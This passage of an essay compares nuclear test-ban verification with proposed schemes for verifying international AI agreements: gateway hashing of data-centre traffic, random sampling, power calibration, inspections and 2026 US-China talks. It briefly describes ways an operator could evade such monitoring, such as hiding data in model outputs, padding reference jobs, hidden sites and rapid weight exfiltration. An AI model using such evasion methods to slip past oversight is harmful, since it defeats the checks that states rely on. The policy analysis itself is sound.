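Each IMS station belongs to its host country, and other states accept its data partly because the equipment signs the data digitally. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, spent years working on how to make such data trustworthy. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes the problem as getting a host and a monitor to trust the same equipment when each assumes that the other will cheat. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public keys for a treaty with many members, because every member can then check a signature.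 In *Data surety demonstrations*, Herrington showed that signing equipment could be added to an existing system as well as built into a new one.

A signature does not protect the sensor itself, so Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes further safeguards, including locked vaults with switches that detect when someone opens them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for data centres. All cables leaving the data centre would pass through a gateway. For each batch of data, the gateway would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The monitor would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the monitor would pick some hashes, and the operator would have to send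 the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the work and compare it with what the operator had declared.

The monitor would not have to check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the monitor checks k of them at random:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one.

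Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters would copy the light in the cables, so the operator could confirm that only hashes reached the monitor, and the monitor could watch for tampering with the hashes.

The team has not yet tested this design on real hardware, and expects a demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. The main known weakness is that an operator could hide information in the answers a model sends to its users. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway would also miss any work whose results stayed inside the building, and anything sent over a connection the monitor did not know about.

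### The secrecy objection

A distant seismometer reveals little besides ground motion, but monitoring equipment in a data centre would be close to valuable models, customers' data and perhaps military work. The models are a particular problem because anyone who copies one can use it, whereas an inspector who sees a warhead does not gain a working weapon.

Baker replies that states have accepted comparable risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid their details. The IAEA has handled confidential information since 1970, and its 1998 history reported no substantiated leaks. Supporters of AI verification add that monitors could use hashes instead of the data and exempt smaller computing projects.

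These replies show that states that trust the precautions will let inspectors near their secrets. Officials can see for themselves that a cover hides a warhead, but they would have to take their engineers' word that hashes and gateways protect their secrets, which is a strong reason for joint trials.

None of this fully answers the objection about military work. START I let either side suspend almost all verification while it was dispersing its nuclear forces in a crisis. An AI agreement with a similar exemption could lose its monitoring when governments were most suspicious of each other. If the agreement exempted military data centres permanently, a state could use them for forbidden training.

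### The same data for everyone, without a verdict

The IDC sends every member state the same recordings and leaves them to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. An AI agreement could share hashes just as widely, but nobody can interpret a hash without the underlying data, and the operator would not want to give that data to foreign governments. The secure facility would have to examine the data and report only whether it matched the operator's declaration. Unlike under the IMS, states would therefore receive a conclusion without the data.

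Both sides would have to trust the facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests small computing clusters that both can guard, and lists building them among the remaining tasks.

The facility could also check how much computation a training run had used, but its verdict on whether the resulting model was dangerous would be much more open to dispute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms-control checks use physical measurements that trained experts can repeat. There is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens.

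Even an agency that measures physical material can take a long time to reach a conclusion. In its report on 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states under its strongest inspection agreements for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Joint calibration on known cases

The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit lasted so long partly because the two governments did not exchange the yields of known explosions until 1988. The AI equivalent would be to run known training jobs on known chips and measure their power use. Monitors could then predict how much power a data centre's declared work should use and compare that with its actual use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this kind of prediction among the problems researchers still have to solve.

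The measurements would soon go out of date, because new chips and software change how much power a job needs. An operator could also run the reference jobs inefficiently, so that its declared work seemed to need more power than it did, and then use the difference for undeclared work.

The two sides should publish the results. According to van der Vink and Paine, opponents of a test ban in the 1980s misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic monitoring and then called that uncertainty a fatal flaw. Secrecy about the official yield formula made their claims harder to refute.

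### Inspections after an anomaly

The CTBT would allow inspections after a suspicious event if it were in force. An AI agreement could allow them when a data centre used more power than its declared work needed, when an operator could not produce the data behind a hash, or when a whistleblower came forward. Inspectors sent to a known data centre would know where to go, which they would not have known after the disputed event near Lop Nor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for technical methods that do not work yet.

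*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on chips work only for chips the monitors know about, so a violator could use small, hidden data centres. The IAEA had the same problem with secret sites in Iraq. Many states have since given it the right to visit a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice, but it still depends mainly on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. Like the CTBT and earlier arms-control treaties, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would protect this kind of intelligence-gathering by forbidding states to interfere with each other's national technical means.

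Inspectors could count the chips in a building but could not tell by looking what the chips had computed earlier. The most demanding audits would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests on hardware samples. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an assessment that such audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Speed and the number of actors

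Inspectors could still find traces of an underground test weeks later. But a data centre operator could move a one-terabyte model elsewhere in 80 seconds over a single link of 100 billion bits per second, then delete the original. The largest data centres could exceed some of the proposed training limits in under a day. Equipment would therefore have to record the evidence while the work was running. Training runs that last months would give monitors time to react, but only if the equipment was already in place.

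An AI agreement would also involve more parties than the early test-ban talks, in which three governments negotiated over tests they ran themselves. Private companies own many of the large AI data centres, and a data centre's owner, the company using its chips and that company's customers may be in different countries. The IAEA is a closer model in this respect because it monitors companies as well as governments in well over a hundred states. Its 2022 verification budget was about $150 million. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same or less, excluding the cost of building monitoring features into the chips.

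### The openings of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, and some companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither step has created a verification system between states.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that in Washington in September they added a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled the next talks for November. Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could be a starting point for joint trials.

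The incident channel is more like a hotline than a monitoring station, because it would carry only what each government chose to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought the channel could remain useful during tensions if it protected sensitive information. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

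Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new American chip limits could strain the improving relations.

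In July 2026 an open letter asked for tools to pace AI development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could learn how much an inspector needs to see and how much a company can safely keep hidden. But a company's pledge gives foreign governments no right to see the evaluators' findings.
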